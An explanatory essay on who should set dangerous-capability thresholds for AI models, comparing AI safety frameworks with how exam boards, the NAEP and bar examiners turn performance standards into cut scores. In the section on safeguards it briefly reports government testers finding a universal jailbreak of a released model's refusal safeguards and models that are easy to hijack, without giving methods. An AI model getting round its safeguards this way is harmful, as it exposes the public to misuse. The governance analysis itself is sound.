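# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds separately from measuring AI model performance

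## What a score says and what a threshold adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do in a field where its help could lead to severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations, as do some government institutes and private testing groups. The result is usually a number, which becomes a reason to hold a model back only once someone has decided what level of ability counts as dangerous. A capability threshold describes that level, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards or restrictions. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether evaluators should also set the threshold and, if not, who should.

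### One trial, two verdicts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on their own through five tasks. Half had only the internet. The other half also had the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The trial measured uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

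One reader might conclude that a restriction would have had nothing to prevent, because the researchers had named that outcome in advance and the models made no visible difference to it. Another reader might look at the rest of the results. The model group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. A reader who thinks a 40% better chance for every would-be attacker is intolerable would want safeguards based on that evidence.

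The second reader relies on the weaker part of the study. Hong and colleagues ran the pooled analysis post hoc, because low completion rates on the individual tasks had limited the power of the planned comparisons to detect a difference. The pooled interval also includes the possibility that models hinder participants. Even if a trial with ten thousand participants measured the uplift as exactly 1.4, the two readers could still disagree about whether 1.4 is too much.

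### Four tasks

Someone has to build the test, run it, set the threshold, and decide whether a given model has crossed it. These are four separate jobs, but they are easy to mistake for one because a single organisation can do them all.

Building a test means choosing tasks and a rule for scoring them. The result is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In the biology trial, the builders counted a participant as successful at cell culture only if they carried the cells through three successive transfers with more than 85% of them alive. This pass mark applies to individual participants and doesn't establish how many would have to succeed for the model to be dangerous.

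A model's test results depend partly on how the tester handles it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. A tester who changes any of these four changes the rate, even though the model is the same.

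Setting a threshold on a test means choosing a cut score, the number at which the verdict changes. Hong and colleagues did not report a cut score, and their work did not require one.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment, except perhaps when the evidence is a single clean score. Somebody may have to weigh a flat main outcome against a positive pooled estimate, and judge whether the testers tried hard enough. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists how to make this decision among its open questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for models that improve after the test. It finds that companies often leave this margin out.

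Older safety fields already partly separate setting thresholds from measuring risk. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk, then compares the two. These steps happen at different times, though one organisation may still take all of them. Aviation goes further, because the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

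### From an acceptable risk to a safeguard

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that before setting capability thresholds, companies should start with a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage might be allowed to rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. The next step is to build a risk model, which traces how an AI capability could lead to the harm, and to look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk model also helps identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

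Their chain goes from a capability in words to the safeguards. A test returns a number, so in practice there is another link between the two. A performance standard describes in words the level that the cut score should mark, and standard setting is the procedure that turns the description into the number, much as examination boards do with pass marks. With all the links in place, an invented case might run like this:

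| Link | Invented example | What the argument for it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a deliberate epidemic | How much risk is worth bearing, and for what benefit |
| Capability threshold | The model can guide a beginner through work that normally takes a trained virologist | Who would misuse that ability, and what else stands in their way |
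| Cut score | Beginners with the model succeed twice as often as those without | Whether the test score tracks the ability |
| Safeguards | Filters on answers, and full access for vetted users only | Whether the measures work against people who want to defeat them |

Settling one row of the table does not settle the others. The risk threshold is a choice about values, and other industries' choices vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly likelihoods from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Testing an AI model cannot show which of these is right. Someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

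Turning a score into a capability threshold requires a claim about what harm the ability could cause. That depends partly on how many capable people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and seldom asked how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. Ziosi and colleagues described much the same gap two years later. Some laws use a cruder stand-in for risk, the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues would keep that as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

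The value of a cut score depends on whether the test measures the right capability. In the biology trial, access to leading models did not significantly raise the number of beginners who finished the work, even though such models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. An expert-level cut score on the written test would therefore not have measured the ability to make a beginner competent. Evaluators can deal with some of this doubt by using two cut scores instead of one. They treat a rule-out score as strong evidence that a capability is absent and a rule-in score as strong evidence that it is present. Results in between call for more work. Even a perfect result doesn't show that a model will never give a harmful answer. Kaur calculates that if a model gives none to 520 independent prompts, one can be 95% confident that it would give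 one to fewer than about 1 in 174 prompts of that kind. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether that is rare enough.

The safeguards also have to work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also completed it 3 times, and a later version 6 times, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Anthropic did not release its model to the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from users the company had not vetted. The Institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general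 way around the safeguards. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, and the companies may have had other reasons for their decisions. Still, two developers who agree entirely about what their models can do could disagree about whether safeguards will prevent misuse.

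Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A company might keep its capability threshold even if the best estimate is that it allows too much risk, because the company doesn't trust the estimate.

### How the costs of error fix the line

Any threshold can clear a dangerous model (a missed danger) or restrict a harmless one (a false alarm). Making it stricter reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing how strict to make the threshold.

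Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let M be the cost of a missed danger and A the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the model unrestricted has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Restriction is the cheaper course when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose the evaluators estimate p at 0.05. Someone who considers a missed danger 99 times worse than a false alarm sets A = 1 and M = 99, which gives a threshold of 1/100, or 0.01. Since 0.05 is above that threshold, they act. Someone who considers a missed danger only 4 times worse has a threshold of 1/5, or 0.20, and does not act. They use the same measurement but reach different decisions because their values differ. At this p, the decision changes when M is 19 times A.

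The rule is standard elsewhere. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same form of it for approving a production process. Doctors use it to decide when a suspected cancer justifies a biopsy, and there it also works in reverse, showing how a given threshold weights the two possible errors. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, note that a doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious cancer, and not below, is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that, by the same arithmetic, a 20% threshold implies a ratio of four. So a person who sets a threshold on the probability of danger has weighted the two errors against each other, whether or not they meant to.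 Vickers and colleagues argue that without a threshold, a predicted risk of 40% is useless for making decisions, because nobody can tell whether 40% is high.

How much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay also affects how much testing is enough. Kaur applies the rule to a regulator who begins undecided and counts an unsafe release as 100 times worse. That regulator needs at least 915 prompts without a single harmful answer to tell a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so half as often. For a rate of 0.01%, the minimum rises to 92,097. If the regulator instead counts an unsafe release as only 4 times worse, the minimum in the 1% case falls to 276. These figures come from a preprint and assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts in real test sets seldom are, so the true requirements are probably higher.

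The division between evaluators supplying p and everyone else supplying A and M is not clean. A test score is not yet a probability. The 85.5% in the biology trial is the probability that models help at all, and the probability that they help enough to be dangerous depends on where the capability threshold is set. M is also partly factual, since it includes how many people would try to misuse the model and how far they would get. The probability that justifies acting also depends on how much the action reduces the risk. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug with a 1% risk of a serious side effect is worth taking above a 10% risk of heart trouble if it removes a tenth of that risk, but above 5% if it removes a fifth. By the same logic, a safeguard that barely works needs stronger evidence of danger to justify its use.

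People who agree on the facts still disagree about how bad it is to set a threshold too high compared with setting it too low. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between these two errors as a choice about values, and favour a wider margin of safety where the harm is large and irreversible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about the thresholds that trigger an outside audit: people differ on how bad a needless audit is compared with failing to audit a dangerous company.

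### Who should draw the line

People disagree about who should set thresholds and how much to rely on them. Some would leave thresholds to the developers, who know their models best and can revise a threshold as fast as the models change. Others would give the job to governments because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on outsiders. A third group would divide the roles among independent bodies, so that no organisation both produces the score and decides what it means. A fourth group doubts that any fixed threshold can be relied on this heavily, and would have decision-makers judge each model on all the evidence, including its safeguards and the setting in which people will use it.

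## How testing bodies set pass marks

Examination boards have been turning descriptions of competence into pass marks for decades, and they usually split the work among several groups. A panel of experts in the field recommends a pass mark. Measurement specialists train the panel and do the calculations. A separate authority, such as a state board of education or a court, then adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation.

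The measurement theorist Michael Kane distinguished a performance standard from a cut score, which he called a passing score. Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* quotes Kane's definition of a performance standard as "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose". For example, "knows the rules of the road well enough to drive alone" is a performance standard, and 43 right answers out of 50 is a cut score. If next year's questions are harder, the cut score should fall even though the performance standard hasn't changed. People who object to a pass mark may therefore disagree with the standard, or they may accept it but think the cut score doesn't match it well.

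Early specialists often assumed that a correct cut score existed and that their job was to estimate it. Most specialists no longer believe this. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, write that even perfectly trained judges using a perfect method would not find a "true" cut score, because the number expresses the judges' combined opinions. Specialists have argued since the 1970s about whether this makes cut scores arbitrary. In practice, they defend a cut score by the procedure used to set it, which Cizek compares to due process in law.

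### The judges and the borderline candidate

Before a panel can choose a pass mark, someone has to write the performance standard. In school testing, policymakers first decide how many levels to report and roughly what each one means, and teachers then describe what a pupil at each level knows and can do. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, recommend that a separate committee write these descriptions in advance and that the policymakers approve them. A vague description gives the panel little help, but a very detailed one will be wrong about many individuals, because people with the same total score have different strengths.

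Zieky and Perie suggest 10 to 15 judges for a panel. For a school test, the judges should know the subject, the curriculum and what pupils actually learn. Together they should also represent the people with a stake in the result, which for a school-leaving test can include universities and employers. These two aims can conflict, since leading experts may expect more of a beginner than ordinary practitioners do. A larger panel usually gives a steadier average, but the usual formula for the margin of error assumes that the organisers chose the judges at random, which they seldom do. Panels also take a lot of time. Zieky and Perie calculate that setting cut scores in two subjects for six school grades, with 13 judges at each two-day meeting, takes 312 days of judges' time.

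Most of the methods depend on judges imagining a borderline candidate, someone at the point where the best candidate who deserves to fail is indistinguishable from the worst who deserves to pass. Thinking about a typical successful candidate doesn't help, because that person should pass comfortably. Leo Nedelsky, who published one of the first methods in 1954, called the borderline candidate the "F-D student", after the American grades on either side of the line. Training sessions try to give all the judges the same picture of this person. The organisers often have the judges sit the test, which also reminds them how hard it is.

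### Judging the questions

Nedelsky's method works only for multiple-choice tests. For each question, each judge crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. Nedelsky assumed that the candidate then guesses at random among the remaining answers, so the expected score on the question is 1 divided by the number left. In an example from Zieky and Perie, the candidate completes a sentence saying that Marian Anderson sings ___ any other contralto. A judge might decide that a borderline candidate would rule out "more well than" and "more better over" but would hesitate between "better than" and "the best of", which makes the expected score 1/2. A judge's cut score is the sum of the expected scores for all the questions, and the panel's cut score is an average across judges.

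Nedelsky's assumption of random guessing is weak, because people with partial knowledge often lean towards the right answer. Judges also can't give a question a value between 1/2 and 1, and they are reluctant to give a 1, which means that every borderline candidate would get the question right. Cizek reports this as a possible reason why Nedelsky's method often produces lower cut scores than the others.

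William Angoff's method, from 1971, avoids the gap and also works for questions that are not multiple-choice. Each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who find probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The judge's cut score is the sum of the probabilities, because that sum is the score a borderline candidate would get on average. Suppose three judges rate a test of four questions:

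| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Judge C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The three sums average 2.5, so the cut score is 2.5 out of 4. Nobody can score 2.5 on this test, so a candidate needs 3 to pass. On a test this short, rounding raises the requirement from 62.5% to 75%. Judges B and C also disagree more than their totals suggest. They differ by 0.2 on each of the first three questions, but their totals are only 0.2 apart because some of the differences cancel out.

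The panel can combine the judges' totals in other ways. A mean lets one very strict or very lenient judge move the result. A median prevents that but ignores how far apart the other judges are. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest totals and averages the rest. Zieky and Perie advise telling the judges about any trimming before calculating the result, so that judges with extreme views don't suspect they are being targeted.

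Angoff's method became the most widely used of those based on judging questions. It mainly assumes that judges can imagine a borderline candidate and predict that person's answers. The evidence for this isn't very encouraging. Cizek and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Impara and Plake in which even teachers who knew both the test and the pupils were not very accurate at predicting how many borderline pupils would answer a question correctly. Impara and Plake preferred a simpler version, in which judges only say whether a borderline candidate would answer the question correctly. Angoff had suggested that version himself, and he described the now usual version, in which judges estimate the probability of a correct answer, in a footnote.

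Robert Ebel's method adds a judgment about how much each question matters. The judges sort the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), which makes 12 groups. For each group, they estimate the percentage of questions that a borderline candidate would get right. The cut score is the sum of each percentage multiplied by the number of questions in its group. In Cizek's example, five judges sort a 100-question test. They expect a borderline candidate to answer all the easy, essential questions correctly but only 70% of the medium, important ones. The weighted average across the groups is 75.26%, so a candidate needs 76 correct answers to pass.

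Ebel's method relies on judges keeping difficulty and relevance separate, which may be hard because the two often go together. It can also embarrass the people who wrote the test, because if judges put questions in the "questionable" group, others might ask why those questions are on the test.

### The Bookmark method

The Bookmark method, which dates from 1996, relies much more on data. Statisticians first estimate how hard each question is from the results of people who have already answered it. The organisers then print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge works through the booklet and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a set chance of answering correctly. Most panels set that chance at about two in three.

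To turn the bookmark into a cut score, statisticians use a model that links a person's ability to the chance of a correct answer. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Solving for ability gives

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

If the panel requires a one-half chance of success, P / (1 − P) equals 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the cut on the ability scale equals the difficulty of the marked question. If the panel requires a two-thirds chance with the bookmark on the same page, P / (1 − P) equals 2, and the cut is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. (Cizek and colleagues give 0.708 because they use 0.67 instead of exactly two-thirds.)

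An increase of 0.69 doubles a person's odds of success on every question. On 30 questions as hard as the marked one, someone exactly at the cut would average 20 right answers instead of 15. In principle, judges who know that the requirement is one-half should put their bookmarks further into the booklet than judges who know it is two-thirds. This would cancel the difference, but only if the judges understand the probabilities well enough to move their bookmarks by the right distance. Cizek and colleagues treat that as an open question. Specialists also disagree about which probability to use. Huynh argued in 2000 for about two-thirds, because a correct answer then carries the most information. Wang argued in 2003 for one-half under the Rasch model, partly because the mathematics is simpler. The choice can change who passes, although neither argument is about how competent a candidate ought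 to be.

The final step turns the ability level into a test score, which can be much higher than the number of pages before the bookmark. Cizek and colleagues describe a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds, on which 12 judges placed bookmarks for the lowest level they were setting. None of them put the bookmark beyond the sixth page, but the cut score was about 15 points. A pupil with a two-thirds chance on the marked question also has some chance on each of the harder ones, which raises the pupil's expected score. A judge who expected the cut score to equal the number of pages before the bookmark would have set a much higher standard than intended.

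### Judging people

Two other methods start with judgments of real candidates. Judges are usually more used to saying whether someone is competent than to predicting how an imaginary person would answer, and Zieky and Perie prefer these methods whenever good judgments of real people are available.

In the borderline group method, the judges name candidates whose skills are on the line between passing and failing. The cut score is the median of those candidates' test scores. The median limits the effect of very high or very low scores, which probably belong to candidates the judges misplaced. The method assumes that the judges know the candidates well and judge the skills that the test measures. The main difficulty is finding enough people, since few candidates are truly borderline. Judges also tend to put candidates in the group when they don't know them well. A wide spread of scores in the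 group suggests that this has happened or that the judges disagree about what borderline means.

In the contrasting groups method, the judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified without knowing their test scores, because otherwise they might measure everyone else against the first few. The organisers then calculate the share of candidates at each score whom the judges considered qualified. These shares usually fluctuate from one score to the next, so a statistician smooths them into a rising curve. The simplest choice of cut score is the score at which the curve reaches 50%.

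That choice treats the two errors as equally bad. In an invented example, half of the candidates who score 60 are qualified, as are two-thirds of those who score 66 and three-quarters of those who score 70. If passing an unqualified person is as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should be 60. If it is twice as bad, the cut score should be 66, where there are two qualified people for every unqualified one. If it is three times as bad, the cut score should be 70. The same rule gave A / (A + M) as the threshold for restricting an AI model, but here it applies to the probability that a person is qualified.

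Of the six methods, only contrasting groups estimates how often each kind of error will occur. The others give the score of a borderline candidate, and someone must then decide separately whether to move the pass mark to allow for the consequences of error. But contrasting groups requires many judgments. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 candidates in each category, which can mean judging far more than 200 when most belong in the same one. The method also assumes that candidates are sorted correctly, and judges may have an incentive to sort them wrongly. For example, teachers may be too generous if they suspect that their judgments will be used to assess their own teaching. The result also depends on who is tested, because the 50% point falls at a lower score in a stronger group.

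### Discussion, and the likely pass rate

Panels usually judge in two or more rounds. Zieky and Perie recommend that judges first record their estimates alone. When estimates for a question differ widely, the leader asks a judge with a high estimate and a judge with a low one to explain their reasons. All the judges may then revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree.

Cizek reproduces a set of Angoff ratings in which 13 judges rated ten questions twice. The judges' cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, but the pass mark, which is the average of those scores, only moved from 72.6% to 73.8%. Closer agreement doesn't prove that a pass mark is better. Cizek summarises research by Fitzpatrick on social influence, which found that discussion can push a group's opinions towards an extreme, and that recording judgments privately and structuring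 the discussion reduce this effect.

Between rounds, the organisers often show the judges how real candidates did on each question. Later they may show what share of candidates would pass with the panel's current cut score. Some specialists object that this information turns a judgment about competence into a judgment about how many people ought to pass. Zieky and Perie reply that every cut score depends on ideas about what people can do, since nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. They add that accurate data is better than each judge's private guess.

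Whether the likely pass rate should affect the pass mark depends partly on the purpose of the test. For licences to practise a profession, the 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted by Cizek and colleagues, say that the pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skill the work requires, and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass. A panel can still use the likely pass rate to check whether it has misjudged the difficulty of the test. But if it has no other reason to doubt its judgment, raising the pass mark because too many people would pass amounts to rationing licences.

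Willem Hofstee's compromise method explicitly takes failure rates into account. Each judge states the lowest and highest cut scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. The organisers average the answers and draw a line on a graph from the highest cut score with the lowest failure rate to the lowest cut score with the highest failure rate. They set the cut score where this line crosses the curve showing what share of candidates would fail at each possible cut score. Sometimes the two do not cross, because no cut score in the judges' range produces a failure rate they would accept.

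### From recommendation to rule

The authority that receives a panel's recommended cut score may have good reasons to change it. Test scores vary from day to day, so if the cut score equals a borderline candidate's average score, about half of borderline candidates will fail. An authority that considers wrongful failure the worse error can lower the cut score, and one that licenses airline pilots will probably raise it. Zieky and Perie say that for most school tests, people disagree about which error is worse. They advise the organisers to document each round of judgments and any later change by the authority, with the reasons for it. An outsider can then see what the panel recommended and what the authority changed.

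Authorities also have to decide how to combine several tests, because the same results can lead to different verdicts even after everyone has agreed on the cut score for each test. Suppose the cut scores are 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra, and a pupil scores 20 and 36. The pupil fails if pupils must pass both tests, but passes if a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on the other. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, also describes a rule, rarely used in schools, that requires success on only one test. Restricting an AI model that crosses any one of several cut scores would follow the same rule.

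### The US national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to show how well the country's schools are doing. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, runs the assessment, but a different body, the National Assessment Governing Board, decides what counts as a good result. Congress created the Board in 1988 as an independent, nonpartisan body that sets policy for the assessment, and its duties include developing the achievement levels (National Assessment Governing Board, 2018).

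The levels are Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Developing Student Achievement Levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2018) requires each level to have a general definition, a specific description for each assessment, a cut score, and sample questions that show what pupils at that level can do. In Kane's terms, the definition and description make up the performance standard. Basic means partial mastery of the knowledge and skills that a grade requires, and Proficient means solid performance. In fourth-grade reading, for example, a Basic pupil can make fairly obvious connections between a text and personal experience, while a Proficient pupil can also draw conclusions from the text.

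The division isn't complete, because the Board also decides which subjects the agency tests and when. But it lets the agency publish a caution about levels it didn't set. NCES's *How the Governing Board Guides the Assessment*, archived in 2008, explained that the law provided for using the levels on a trial basis and that readers should interpret them with caution. It added that both the agency and the Board found the levels useful for following trends. Outside evaluators have been harsher about how the Board set the levels. The stakes for individual pupils are low, since NAEP reports on the nation, the states and some large urban school districts, and pupils don't pass or fail.

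### The bar examination

Most people who want to practise law in the United States must pass a bar examination. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit organisation, produces the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) and puts scores on a common scale. Each state or territory that uses the examination sets its own passing score, often by an order of its supreme court. A candidate can transfer a score to another jurisdiction, but that jurisdiction decides whether the score meets its own standard, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*.

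NCBE is replacing the examination with the NextGen UBE, which 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions took for the first time in July 2026. To advise jurisdictions on a passing score, NCBE brought together more than 80 panel members from 43 jurisdictions. Their two days of training covered what a minimally qualified candidate is like. According to The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, the panel used a modified Angoff method and worked with answers from over 2,000 candidates who had taken a full-length prototype. NCBE also compared the results of people who had taken both the old and new examinations, and modelled how different passing scores would affect pass rates.

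NCBE (2025) then recommended a range, 610 to 620 on a scale from 500 to 750, and left the choice within it to the jurisdictions. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches this point for point with the range of 260 to 270 that jurisdictions already used on the old scale. By August 2026, NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* listed these decisions:

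| NextGen passing score | Equivalent on the old scale | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| 610 | 260 | Iowa, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington |
| 612 | 262 | Guam, Palau |
| 614 | 264 | Indiana |
| 615 | 265 | Northern Mariana Islands; Oregon for July 2026 only |
| 616 | 266 | Connecticut, District of Columbia, Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, Virgin Islands |
| 620 | 270 | Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont |

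A candidate who scores 615 therefore passes in Indiana but fails in Illinois, although both states use the same examination and accept the score. States also change their pass marks independently of one another. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, Illinois required 266 and Idaho 270 in 2025. For the new NextGen examination, Illinois has raised its pass mark to the equivalent of 270 and Idaho has lowered its own to the equivalent of 266. Oregon required 274 until 2020, lowered the mark to 266 for one examination during the pandemic, and settled on 270 in 2021. Its supreme court then chose 615 for the first NextGen examination and 620 for later ones.

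Every jurisdiction on the list chose a score within the range recommended by NCBE, which has no power to set the pass mark. This may not mean that NCBE's advice carries great weight, because the range reproduces the one the jurisdictions were already using, and most of them could have followed the advice without changing anything. The 80 panel members' judgments were only one of several inputs, and it is hard to tell from the final range how much difference they made.

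Courts consider more than a candidate's competence when they set passing scores. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2024) recalled that its members had adopted the UBE unanimously but had split 6 to 3 over a passing score of 264. Replying to a dissent that accused it of lowering standards, the court pointed to the scores that neighbouring states required, since graduates may want to practise across the border. Joan Howarth, a law professor who has written a book on licensing lawyers, told the ABA Journal that past passing rates in many jurisdictions owed more to "intuition, protectionist politics and tradition" than to the science of testing. Jurisdictions had for years been able to use a common, professionally designed test without a comparable basis for their passing scores, and Howarth welcomed NCBE's study as perhaps the first serious national attempt at standard setting for the bar.

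## The case for letting developers set their own thresholds

The organisation that writes the American bar examination recommends a passing score, but the courts choose it. AI developers mostly choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them themselves. Defenders of this arrangement say that developers have access to their own models, know how people might misuse them, and can act quickly. They add that outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold it published before seeing any results.

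Developers began setting their own thresholds in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy then, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a primer on such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set the thresholds themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but not published it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds.

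### Access, speed and a promise made early

Access matters because a test result depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, testers inside a company can keep versions of the model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, train those versions further on the ability in question, and ask the people who built the model how to get the most out of it. They can also test the model while it is still in training.

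Developers' claim to know more about misuse is weaker. They study how attackers might use their models and can watch what customers do with models already on the market. But the Frontier Model Forum itself describes this work as spread across developers, independent researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Much of what a company knows about attackers comes from people it has hired or consulted.

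Thresholds need to be updated quickly because benchmarks become outdated. Once the best models all score near the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to replace both the test and any cut score based on it. A legislature would struggle to keep up. California's main AI safety law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below that line. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The state will review the line once a year from 2027. This example is a stronger argument against using computing power to estimate risk than against letting governments set thresholds, since a government could also base thresholds on capabilities.

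A company that waits for test results before deciding what counts as dangerous already has a model it wants to sell, and therefore a reason to find the score harmless. If it has committed in advance to adding certain safeguards once a model can do certain things, it has less room to talk itself out of them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that these if-then commitments keep companies from paying for safeguards too early or rushing to add them too late. Stelling and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the frameworks, agree that an explicit limit makes any later weakening easier to see.

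### Two thresholds in sequence

Most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. The first, which the Forum calls an enabling capability threshold, marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that would help someone develop a biological weapon.

A company may still sell a model that crosses this threshold. It adds safeguards, then applies an acceptable deployment threshold to the risk that remains. Decision-makers judge that risk by considering what the model can do, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how well society could cope with misuse. A similar threshold applies to further training.

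Most developers keep their testers apart from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders. According to Stelling and colleagues, the leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions. So developers can separate measurement from decision to some extent, but everyone involved answers to the same company.

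### From a described ability to a number

"PhD level proficiency in biology" is a performance standard, but a tester needs a cut score. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to get closer to a cut score, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

The quickest test, which usually takes a few days, is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already released safely. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, testing can stop there. If it is stronger, testers look for a bottleneck, something that now prevents most people from carrying out an attack. If experts say the bottleneck is laboratory skill, testers measure whether the model can supply it. Finally, they can simulate a large part of the attack with harmless substitutes and compare how beginners do with and without the model.

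For bottleneck tests, the cut score often comes from human experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, its published report on the model, compared the model with medical professionals on virology troubleshooting questions. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the model's answers about bioweapons with those of people at several levels of expertise. The justification is that if a beginner with the model still does much worse than an expert, lack of expertise is still an obstacle for attackers.

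This supports a rule-out score better than a rule-in score. It assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, and that the experts have picked the right bottleneck. A model that is poor at inventing new biological threats might still help someone make a known one. An attacker could also combine two models, each of which fails the test alone.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting such tests, under which a report earns full, half or no credit on each of 28 criteria. For full credit on one of them, a company must say which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, why, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the paper's invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level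 skill, because choosing among written answers is much easier than helping with a real experiment. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of danger and calls for further testing.

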